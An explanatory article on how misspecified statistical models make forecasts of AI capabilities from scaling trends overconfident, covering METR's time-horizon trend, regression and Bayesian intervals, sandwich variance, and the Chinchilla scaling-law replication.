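# Model misspecification in forecasts of AI capabilities from scaling trends

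## How a fitted trend becomes a capability forecast

Trend extrapolation is one of the main ways to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. A forecaster collects measurements of past systems, fits a curve to them, and extends the curve to a later year or a larger scale of training. The curve comes from a statistical model, which is a mathematical description of how the measurements arise, not an AI model like GPT-4. The statistical model is misspecified when no curve in the family the forecaster chose matches the process that produced the data. The textbook example is fitting a straight line to a process that slowly bends.

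Misspecification makes a forecast's stated margin of error especially unreliable. A forecaster who reports "2029, give or take a year" has usually computed both the date and the margin from one fitted curve, assuming the curve has the right shape. If the shape is wrong, the margin can be narrow and the true date can still fall outside it. There are few past cases to show how often this happens. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that some forecasting inputs, including scaling laws, have predictive value. They also find that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check its calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur.

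### The steps of a forecast

The forecaster first picks a capability measure, such as the share of test questions an AI system answers correctly or the length of the tasks it can finish. This choice limits the shape the trend can take. A percentage score cannot pass 100, so its curve must flatten even if the underlying ability keeps growing, whereas task length has no ceiling. The forecaster then chooses a functional form, which is a family of curves such as straight lines, power laws or S-curves, and estimates which curve in the family to use, normally the one closest to the data. Extending that curve past the data gives the forecast, and the imprecision of the estimation gives an interval around it.

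The data mainly constrain the estimates of the curve's parameters. They constrain the choice of functional form less, because several families of curves can pass close to the same points. They include no observations from the range being forecast.

### Two cases: training loss and task length

A scaling law is a fitted relation between training resources and the performance of an AI system. The classic kind predicts a language model's training loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next piece of text, from the number of adjustable parameters in the model and the amount of text in its training data. A developer trains a range of small models, records the loss of each, and fits a formula to the results, usually with five constants. The developer then uses the formula to predict the loss of a model far too expensive to train as an experiment.

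The other case concerns time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that these systems can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that take a person anywhere from about a second to many hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, estimated the rest, and ran each AI system about eight times per task. They then analyzed the results in two stages.

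The first stage fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0, to the successes and failures of each AI system separately:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are the two quantities to estimate. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the human completion time of tasks that the AI system completes with 50% probability. The steepness β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. With β equal to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the AI system would complete 27% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 12% of tasks four times as long. The horizon measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long the AI system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several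 times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The second stage draws a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon against the release date d:

log h = a + b × d

If the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line over time, the horizon grows exponentially. With a base-2 logarithm, the slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, and 1/b is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (released in 2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (released in 2025), with a doubling time of 207 days over the whole period.

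Release dates enter only at the second stage. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that nothing in the first stage forces the horizons to grow exponentially, so the growth is an empirical finding. They also point out that each dot on METR's chart is itself a statistical estimate, unlike the carbon dioxide readings to which commentators have compared it. Any errors in the logistic fits therefore carry over into the second line. The measure also has a limited range. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

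The two cases differ in their horizontal axis, which is system size for a scaling law and calendar date for a trend over time. A developer fitting a scaling law chooses the size of each small system and can train more of them, but nobody can rerun 2019 to 2025 to collect more data. The date also doesn't itself affect an AI system; it stands in for computing power, training methods, money and anything else that changed over the same period.

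### Regression and its intervals, on five points

Take five invented AI systems, released one year apart in years 0 to 4, with horizons of 2, 4, 16, 32 and 64 minutes. To base 2, the logarithms are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Regression estimates how one quantity varies with another. Its commonest form, ordinary least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps to the points. For these five the line is

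log₂ h = 1.0 + 1.3 × years

which means 1.3 doublings a year, or one every 9.2 months.

The standard error of the slope is the typical amount by which the estimate would move if the forecaster could draw fresh data from the same process. It depends on how widely the points scatter around the line (here about 0.32 doublings) and on how far apart the dates lie, and it comes to 0.10. A 95% confidence interval is a range for a fitted quantity, built to contain the true value 95% of the time if the assumptions of the model hold. For the slope it runs from 0.98 to 1.62 doublings a year, so the doubling time lies between 7.4 and 12.2 months. (The multiplier on the standard error is 3.18 rather than the familiar 1.96, because five points give only a rough idea of the scatter.)

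The bootstrap gives a similar answer through repeated resampling. The forecaster draws five systems at random from the original five, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The forecaster then refits the line and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the resulting slopes estimates the uncertainty in the fitted slope. For example, a draw that omits the last system and includes the third twice gives a slope of 1.42 doublings a year.

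METR's bootstrap resamples families of related tasks, then tasks, then individual runs, 10,000 times. The resulting 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, describes how the estimate would vary with another set of similar tasks. Every resample keeps the same AI systems, fits a straight line, and treats the human task times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, added the uncertainty in those times. This widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant.

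Extended to year 6, two years after the last system, the invented line reaches 8.8 doublings above one minute, or 7.4 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the line's height there is 2.9 to 19 hours. But a system released in year 6 will not fall exactly on the line, just as the first five did not. A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, so it adds this scatter to the estimation error and runs from 2.3 to 24 hours. With a thousand data points instead of five, the confidence interval would shrink almost to nothing, but the prediction interval would not, because individual systems would still scatter around the line.

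### Four sources of error

The statistician Rob Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty in a forecast from past data in *Prediction intervals too narrow* (Hyndsight, 2014): the random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model for the historical data, and whether the process behind those data will continue. The standard regression intervals for the five points treat these sources as follows.

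| Source of error | In the five-point example | In the confidence interval for the line? | In the prediction interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scatter | The next AI system lands above or below the line | No | Yes |
| Parameter error | Five points give an imprecise slope | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong functional form | Growth was slowing all along, too gently to notice | No | No |
| Later change in the process | A new training method arrives in year 5 and growth speeds up | No | No |

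Many published prediction intervals include even less than the last column. Hyndman observes that intervals for time-series models generally account only for random error. When he and his co-authors checked intervals against data they had held back, they found that nominal 95% intervals from one widely used family of models could contain only 71% to 87% of outcomes. Those series were unrelated to AI, so the figures do not transfer directly to AI forecasts, but the omissions behind them are the same.

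Central banks sort forecast errors in much the same way, and *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, adds mismeasurement of the starting point to the list. Time horizons are subject to a lot of measurement error. In a later METR note, one of the 2025 paper's main authors gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

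A task suite that happens to be easy raises the measured horizons of all AI systems together but barely changes the slope, so it does fairly little harm to a long-range forecast. Kwa and colleagues start from o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes, and assume a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is then about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

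A wrong functional form or a later change in the process distorts the forecast through the slope. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the 2019–2025 trend to the one-month horizon and got a central date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They perturbed the tasks, the runs, the choice of AI systems, the human times and several settings of the fit, all of which fall under the first two rows of the table or under measurement. They write in the caption to their sensitivity analysis that it leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, "which are responsible for the majority of our uncertainty." The two-year interval therefore omits most of the uncertainty they acknowledge. For example, a line fitted only to the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 puts half the probability in late 2026 and 2027, before that interval begins. That line rests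 on seven systems, and Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in it.

Forecasts from scaling laws for loss are subject to the same four errors. More small training runs can reduce the parameter error, but not the random scatter of individual runs around the curve. Loss may still depart from the formula beyond the largest of those runs, and the developer may change the training data or the system's design before the large run being forecast.

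### Beyond the range of the data

Interpolation estimates a value between observed points, and extrapolation estimates one outside them. The ordinary formulas already make the second less precise. For a straight line, the standard error of its height at date x is

s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

where s is the scatter around the line, n the number of points, x̄ the average date, and S the sum of squared distances of the dates from that average. The second term grows with distance, because a small error in the slope swings the far end of the line a long way. In the invented example the 95% confidence interval is a factor of 1.4 in either direction at year 2, in the middle of the data, and a factor of 2.5 at year 6.

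That widening accounts only for uncertainty in the slope. If the forecaster chose the wrong curve, the data limit its error between observed points but not past the last one. Suppose the forecaster fits a quadratic, which can bend, to the same five systems. The best fit bends slightly downward, and over the five years of data it differs from the straight line by at most about 10% of the horizon. At year 6, the quadratic predicts 3.7 hours and the line predicts 7.4. At year 10, the quadratic predicts 13 hours, while the line predicts 273, with a 95% prediction interval from 40 to about 1,870 hours. The quadratic's forecast is well below that interval, even though the interval spans a factor of 47.

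Forecasters often defend a chosen curve with R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that the curve accounts for. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared gaps around the curve to the sum of squared gaps around the average, so a value of 1 means a perfect fit. In the example, R-squared is 0.983 for the straight line and 0.987 for the quadratic, which doesn't help in choosing between the forecasts of 273 hours and 13 hours.

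An exponential fit can easily have a high R-squared when the data span many doublings. METR's time horizons rose by almost twelve doublings between GPT-2 and o3. If the systems were spread evenly over that range, they could typically miss the fitted line by half a doubling, a factor of 1.4, and R-squared would still be near 0.98. Kwa and colleagues report at least 0.96 for their exponential fit. This is good evidence against the linear and hyperbolic curves they also plotted, which both fit badly, but weak evidence against a curve that stays close to an exponential for six years and then diverges from it.

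In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve, whose growth peaks and then slows, to METR's horizon estimates for 15 leading AI systems. METR reports an R-squared of 0.98 for its own fit to these estimates. Growth in the S-curve peaked on 6 June 2025, before the paper was written. One weakness of the S-curve fit is that it minimises squared error in the horizon rather than in its logarithm, so the few longest horizons dominate it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani present the fit as a sign that exponential forecasts are fragile, but they call continued exponential growth plausible.

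METR objects to fitting S-curves because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a sound reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it also means that a plateau could be coming without showing in the data so far. Kwa and colleagues accept this, writing that without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

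## What a confidence interval means when the model is wrong

A confidence interval from a misspecified model still has an exact meaning, but it describes a different quantity from the one the forecaster wants. As data accumulate, the fitted curve converges to the curve in the chosen family that is closest to the process that generated the data. The interval describes the remaining uncertainty about that closest curve. When the forecast extrapolates beyond the data, that curve can differ from the truth by many times the interval's width.

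### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the typical time horizon of AI systems, in doublings above one minute, follows the curve

y = t + 0.1t²

where t is the time in years. Growth starts at one doubling a year and gradually speeds up. Individual systems scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. A forecaster who doesn't know any of this measures 15 systems spread evenly over years 0 to 4 and fits a straight line.

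Over those four years, the straight line closest to t² in the least-squares sense is 4t − 8/3. Putting this in place of t² gives the line that the forecaster's estimate approaches:

y = t + 0.1 × (4t − 8/3) = 1.4t − 0.267

Within the data, this line is never more than 0.27 doublings from the curve, which is less than the scatter of individual systems, and R-squared is about 0.96. At year 8, however, the curve reaches 14.4 doublings and the line only 10.93. The shortfall of 3.47 doublings is a factor of 11, so the line gives a horizon of 33 hours where the curve gives 360.

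| At year 8, in doublings | 15 systems | 150 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the line's height | ±0.95 | ±0.28 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new system | ±1.2 | ±0.7 |
| Shortfall of the best line | 3.47 | 3.47 |

Using ten times as many systems narrows the confidence interval to less than a third of its width but does not change the shortfall. If the forecaster repeated the exercise many times with new systems, slightly more than 95% of the confidence intervals would contain 10.93, and almost none would contain 14.4.

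The shortfall also grows faster than the interval. It equals 0.1 × ((t − 2)² − 4/3), so it rises with the square of the distance from the middle of the data, while the interval widens roughly in proportion to that distance. By year 12 the line is 9.9 doublings too low, but the interval from 15 systems is only ±1.6.

A careful forecaster would check for a bend by adding a t² term and dividing its estimated coefficient by the standard error. The true coefficient is 0.1 and the standard error with 15 systems is about 0.065, so the expected ratio is about 1.5. The usual threshold for a sample of this size is 2.18, so the forecaster would miss the bend in about seven data sets out of ten. With 150 systems, the expected ratio is 4.9 and the forecaster would almost always find the bend. If the forecaster kept the t² term whatever the test result, the 95% interval at year 8 would be about ±5.0 doublings.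 Fifteen systems don't justify a narrower interval unless something else rules out a bend. The straight line's interval is only ±0.95 doublings mostly because the line assumes that the t² coefficient is exactly zero.

### What the estimate approaches

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) gives the general theory of such fits. Maximum likelihood, the most common method of estimation, selects the parameter values under which the model assigns the highest probability to the observed data. For a line with normally distributed scatter of constant size, it selects the same line as least squares. The classical results for this method assume that some parameter value makes the model exactly right. Halbert White studied the case where none does, and he credits Robert Berk and Peter Huber with first showing, independently, that the estimate can still converge to a definite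 limit.

That limit is the parameter value with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Let g be the true probability density of an observation X, and f_θ the density under the model with parameter θ. The divergence is

D(g, f_θ) = E[log g(X) − log f_θ(X)]

where E is the average over data from the true process. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and a model that gives heads 50%. The divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5), or 0.082 with natural logarithms. Over 100 tosses the average difference in log-probability adds up to 8.2, which means that the true coin typically gives the results a probability about 3,700 times higher than the model does.

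We can minimise this quantity by maximum likelihood without knowing g. Because log g(X) does not involve θ, the θ with the smallest divergence also has the largest expected log-likelihood, E[log f_θ(X)]. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood approaches this expectation, and the maximum likelihood estimate normally approaches the same θ. Econometricians call this value, written θ*, the pseudo-true parameter, and it gives the best-fitting approximation in the family. For straight lines with normal scatter of a fixed size, the divergence is proportional to the average squared gap between the line and the true curve, so the fitted line in the example approaches 1.4t − 0.267, which minimises that gap.

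White warns in the abstract that the limit "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest", where consistent means approaching the true value. This depends on which part of the model is wrong. If the trend is straight and only the assumed distribution of the scatter is wrong, a least-squares slope still approaches the true slope. If the trend is curved, there is no single true slope, and the fitted line's height at year 8 converges to the wrong number.

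### The sandwich variance

The ordinary formula for the standard error also assumes that the model is correct. White's replacement is nicknamed the "sandwich", and *5601 Notes* (Geyer, 2013), a set of University of Minnesota course notes, derives it in a few steps.

Write ℓ(θ) for the log-likelihood of n independent observations. Its slope is zero at the estimate θ̂, because the estimate sits at the peak. If θ̂ is close to θ*, a straight-line approximation to the slope gives

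0 ≈ ℓ′(θ*) + ℓ″(θ*) × (θ̂ − θ*)

and rearranging gives

θ̂ − θ* ≈ ℓ′(θ*) / (−ℓ″(θ*))

The numerator is a sum of n terms, one from each observation. These terms, the scores, average zero at θ*. If V is the variance of a single score, the sum has variance nV. The denominator is close to nJ, where J is the average curvature of the log-likelihood per observation. The variance of the estimate around θ* is therefore about nV/(nJ)², or

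J⁻¹ V J⁻¹ / n

With several parameters, J and V are matrices, and the sandwich formula for the variance is J⁻¹VJ⁻¹/n. J measures how sharply the log-likelihood peaks, and a sharper peak means the estimate moves less. V measures how much individual observations differ in how far, and in which direction, they shift the estimate. When the model is correct, V equals J and the formula reduces to the ordinary variance, J⁻¹/n. V and J generally differ when the model is wrong, and White based a test for misspecification on that difference.

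For the slope of a regression line, the two formulas are

ordinary variance = s² / S

sandwich variance = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² rᵢ² / S²

where rᵢ is the vertical gap between point i and the line, s² is the average squared gap (with a small correction for sample size), and S is the sum of squared distances of the dates from their average. The ordinary formula applies one average scatter everywhere. The sandwich formula gives extra weight to gaps at the two ends of the data, where a point has the most influence on the slope.

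Standard errors from this formula, which most software calls "robust", are known for protecting against scatter that is larger in some places than in others. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Brown and colleagues, 2019) points out that they are equally valid when the true relation is curved, a less well-known result that White published in 1980. Robust standard errors can be larger or smaller than ordinary ones. In the paper's regression of homelessness on the features of 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, the robust standard error for the share of industrial property was 1.8 times the ordinary one, which cut the ratio of estimate to standard error from 2.8 to 1.5. For median income, it was only 0.58 times the ordinary one.

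Resampling whole data points does the same job as the sandwich formula, which Buja and colleagues show is a limiting case of this bootstrap. The previous section's bootstrap of five invented systems worked this way, since each draw kept a system's date and horizon together. The more common residual bootstrap keeps the dates fixed and shuffles the gaps between the points and the line, so it assumes that the line is right. METR's bootstrap, which keeps every AI system in each resample, isn't robust to the shape of the trend either.

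The justification for robust formulas assumes a large sample, and these formulas are more sensitive to extreme points than the ordinary formula. The economists Imbens and Kolesar recommend routinely adjusting them for small samples, and a trend through 15 AI systems uses a small sample. The simple sandwich formula also assumes independent observations, but successive AI systems from one developer share much of their design and data.

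### Freedman's objection

In the line-through-a-curve example, the sandwich formula makes almost no difference. If we treat the dates as random draws from years 0 to 4, the robust variance of the slope is about 8% larger than the ordinary variance. This widens the interval at year 8 by only about 4%, although the line is 3.47 doublings too low there. An 8% difference would also be very hard to detect in a sample of 15, so a test that compares the two variances is unlikely to reveal the misspecification.

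The statistician David Freedman argued in *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2006) that if a model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct too, and robust ones will not help much. If the model is badly wrong, robust standard errors do not account for the bias, which may be large. Freedman saw no clear reason for applied researchers to care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

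Buja and colleagues quote this remark and reply that flawed models are a fact of life. Some flaws go undetected, and researchers tolerate others for the sake of a simple summary, so they need a useful way to interpret the parameter. Buja and colleagues interpret the least-squares slope as an average of the slopes of the lines between every pair of data points, with each pair weighted by its squared horizontal distance. The two are exactly equal, whether or not the underlying relation is straight.

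This is a good defence of the slope as a description of the data. On the invented curve, the slope between years t₁ and t₂ is 1 + 0.1 × (t₁ + t₂), and the weighted average over years 0 to 4 is 1.4 doublings a year. Reporting 1.4 as the average pace of those years is correct, and the robust interval around it fairly describes how precisely the data determine it. But the forecast for year 8 depends on the average pace from year 4 to year 8, which is 2.2 doublings a year. So even if one accepts the reply when the slope is used to describe the data, Freedman's objection still holds when it is used to extrapolate.

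### The approximation depends on where the data lie

A best-fitting line is best for a particular spread of dates. Buja and colleagues prove that if the true relation is curved, two studies of the same relation can have different best lines simply because their data cover different ranges. If the relation is straight, this cannot happen. On the invented curve:

| Years observed | Best slope (doublings a year) | Doubling time | Line's value at year 8 |
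|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1.2 | 10 months | 9.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.6 | 7.5 months | 11.9 |
| 0 to 4 | 1.4 | 8.6 months | 10.9 |
| 0 to 8 | 1.8 | 6.7 months | 13.3 |

None of these differences come from sampling error, because the slopes are the ones that unlimited data would give. Two forecasters who use different windows could each correctly compute a narrow interval for "the doubling time", and the two intervals might not overlap. A reader could also mistake the difference between the first two rows for a sudden acceleration at year 2, although the curve bends at the same rate throughout.

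The problem is also harder to see when the data cover a shorter period. Over any two-year window, the best line stays within 0.07 doublings of the curve, far too close to distinguish from a perfect fit when systems scatter by 0.3. Over eight years, it misses by about 1.07 doublings at each end. Buja and colleagues note that, in general, a model looks more nearly correct over a narrow range, and that every model has a limited range in which it is an acceptable approximation.

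They are also wary of checking the residuals and altering the model until they look right. They think every regression should include diagnostics, but that choosing a model by its fit to the data can invalidate the intervals computed afterwards in unpredictable ways. A forecaster who tests for curvature, fails to find it and then reports the straight line's interval has made this mistake. The interval is calculated as if the trend were certain to be straight, even though the test would usually have missed a curve.

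*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) extends this reasoning from straight lines to regression in general, including any fit that minimises some measure of error. The constants in a scaling law can therefore depend on which sizes of system a developer chose to train, and a logistic estimate of a time horizon can depend on the mix of task lengths in the test suite. In both cases the dependence disappears only if the formula is exactly right.

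*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) advises researchers to treat predictions from a best approximation as "for populations rather than at fixed regressor locations". The best line has the smallest average squared error over new cases whose dates are distributed like the old ones, but a forecast for year 8 concerns a single date outside their range.

### Bayesian intervals

Bayesian forecasters start from a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters before seeing the data, and combine it with the likelihood to get a posterior, the distribution after seeing the data. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. The posterior assigns probability only to curves in the chosen family, so this approach does not correct for a wrong model, even though the prior can carry outside knowledge and the posterior is a full distribution. If the family contains only straight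 lines, any curve with a bend has probability zero from the start, and no amount of data can raise it.

When the model is right and the sample is large, credible intervals nearly coincide with confidence intervals, because the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that when the model is wrong, the posterior still becomes normal and concentrates on the same θ* that maximum likelihood approaches. Its variance is J⁻¹/n, but the estimate varies from sample to sample with the sandwich variance J⁻¹VJ⁻¹/n. Credible intervals therefore have the right centre for θ* but, in general, the wrong width. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, relaxes the theorem's technical conditions by replacing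 the usual smoothness assumptions with a requirement on the shape of the likelihood and prior.

Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example in which the model assumes normal data with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, but the true standard deviation is σ. The model's 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample mean, but it would have to extend 1.96σ/√n to contain the true mean 95% of the time. It contains the true mean only 67% of the time if σ is 2, 16% if σ is 10, and more than 99.9% if σ is 0.5. Larger samples do not help, since both widths shrink at the same rate.

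Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, proposes replacing the original posterior with a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with the sandwich variance. Müller shows that in large samples, decisions about the pseudo-true parameter generally have a lower expected loss when they are based on this replacement. This is the Bayesian equivalent of switching to robust standard errors, and it has the same limit. In the running example, a Bayesian with a nearly flat prior over straight lines gets about the same ±0.95 interval around 10.93 as the ordinary regression, and Müller's correction would widen it by only a few per cent.

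### Tempered posteriors

Another remedy is to give the data less weight. A tempered posterior, also called a power posterior or α-posterior, raises the likelihood to a power α before combining it with the prior:

tempered posterior ∝ (likelihood)^α × prior

Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary posterior. If α is 0.25, four observations carry the weight of one. In large samples the centre stays at the maximum likelihood estimate and the variance becomes J⁻¹/(αn), so an α of 0.25 doubles the width of the interval. In the example from Kleijn and van der Vaart with σ equal to 2, this doubling restores the credible interval's 95% coverage.

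The forecaster has to choose α without knowing σ. Wu and Martin (2020) compare several methods of choosing it in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. With more than one parameter there may be no correct choice, because α rescales the whole variance matrix by a single factor. Even in the running example, the variance of the line's height in the middle of the data needs no correction, while the variance of its slope needs an 8% correction. *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors* (2024) contrasts this uniform rescaling with an alternative that can adjust each part of the matrix.

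Tempering can also improve predictions when data are scarce, but *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) finds that the advantage disappears as the sample grows, whether or not the model is correct. With enough data, the tempered and ordinary posteriors both concentrate on the same θ* and so give the same predictions.

If α is small enough, a tempered interval can be wide enough to reach the truth. To stretch the interval at year 8 from 10.93 to 14.4, α would have to be so small that the entire data set counted as about one observation. This is true for 15 systems and for 150, so α would have to fall in proportion to 1/n. Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson have proposed "coarsened" posteriors whose power does decline at this rate, so that extra data stop narrowing the distribution beyond a certain point. The resulting interval better reflects doubt about the shape of the trend. But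 its width depends on how wrong the forecaster expects the model to be, and in the running example the line fits the 15 points so well that the forecaster would have no reason from the data to choose a value near one observation.

### When to act on the best approximation

A forecaster could still argue that the best-fitting line is the most sensible basis for a decision when nothing better is available. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) examines when this would be rational. The paper sets sampling error aside by imagining a decision-maker who knows the distribution of the observable data perfectly but doubts the model that connects it to the quantity of interest. In one example, which resembles trend extrapolation, a researcher fits a logistic curve and wants the probability of an outcome at values of x that are not in the data.

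Andrews and colleagues find that a Bayesian decision-maker would settle on the pseudo-true value only under special priors that treat misspecification as negligible. The decision-maker must keep believing that the error is as small as possible even after seeing the model fit badly. Slightly different priors lead to very different conclusions. Andrews and colleagues also quote Müller's own condition for the sandwich approach, that the inference makes sense only if the pseudo-true parameter remains the object of interest. It rarely does in a capability forecast, because people want to know what AI systems will be able to do in a given year, and the height of a best-fitting line matters only as a guide to that.

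Andrews and colleagues instead construct intervals for the true value, centred on the pseudo-true value and with a width proportional to the misfit that remains at the model's best fit. A model that fits the data poorly gets a wide interval, and no one has to set a maximum error in advance. The intervals have the stated coverage on average under any prior that, after a suitable weighting, treats errors in all directions as equally likely.

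That condition is hard to accept for a trend over time. Trends usually bend smoothly, so a straight line's errors at neighbouring dates tend to have the same sign and to grow past the end of the data. In the running example, the typical gap between line and curve is 0.12 doublings within the data and 3.47 at year 8. Misfit within the data is then a poor guide to misfit beyond it, and a method that uses the first to scale its estimate of the second needs an argument for why they should be similar.

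Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Andrews and colleagues note that if misspecification could take any form and any size, every value of the unknown quantity would be compatible with the data. Observed misfit puts only a lower limit on how wrong the model is, so the upper limit has to come from outside the fit, such as from a bound on how sharply the trend can bend. If the forecaster with 15 systems assumes that the coefficient of t² lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the best line could be up to 3.47 doublings too high or too low at year 8. An interval that allows for both this and estimation error would be about ±4.4 doublings instead of ±0.95.

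## Fitting scaling laws for training loss

A developer who forecasts training loss usually fits a formula with five constants:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable parameters in the AI system, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. L is the loss at the end of training, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gives to the correct next token, averaged over the text. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, made the formula standard. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), by Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, traces it to a 2019 paper by Jonathan Rosenfeld and co-authors.

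E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because most text could continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. With α near 0.35, doubling the number of parameters reduces A/N^α by about 21%.

One later fit of the formula, described below, gives these values for two DeepMind systems trained with roughly equal amounts of computation:

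| | Parameters | Tokens | Floor E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The floor, E, makes up more than 90% of the loss, so a forecast of how much further the loss can fall depends heavily on the estimate of E.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP), so with a fixed budget C a larger system has to train on less text. Replacing D with C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best split:

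α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

For Chinchilla the two sides are 0.0283 and 0.0275, so its split is close to the best one. For Gopher they are 0.018 and 0.048, so it was too large for its data. The best N grows in proportion to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). If the exponents are equal, a is one half, and model size and data should grow at the same rate.

### The usual procedure

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 systems, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. For each one they took the residual r, the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss. They then looked for the constants that minimise the sum of a penalty called the Huber loss:

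H(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ × (|r| − δ/2) otherwise

This total is called the fitting error below, to avoid confusion with training loss. With Hoffmann and colleagues' δ of 0.001, a run that misses the curve by 1% counts 19 times as much as one that misses by 0.1%, compared with 100 times as much under least squares. They found that a larger δ made the curve follow the smallest runs too closely and predict larger, held-out runs poorly.

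No formula gives the best values of the five constants directly. A local optimiser starts from trial values and adjusts them until the fitting error stops falling, but it may stop at values that are only better than those nearby. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran the local optimiser L-BFGS from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the result with the lowest fitting error. For the intervals, they refitted the formula to 100 random samples, each containing 80% of the data, and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles.

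### The Chinchilla replication

Hoffmann and colleagues used the five-constant formula to estimate a, the growth exponent for system size, and published an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455. They also estimated a with two methods that did not use the formula, and got intervals of 0.488 to 0.502 and 0.462 to 0.534, neither of which overlaps the first.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit. They extracted the data from a scatter plot in the original PDF, reading each run's size and compute from its point's position and its loss from the point's colour. The colour scale had only 256 shades, so the losses were precise only to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five with very high losses, which had the fewest tokens per parameter.

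Their standard error for a was 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 2,500 times as much data, or 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

The cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. This made the loss values so small that the optimiser stopped early, both in the main fit and in the bootstrap. The bootstrap estimates barely moved from their starting values, so they agreed closely with one another. A lead author on the original paper confirmed this explanation.

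| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) | With the five outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |

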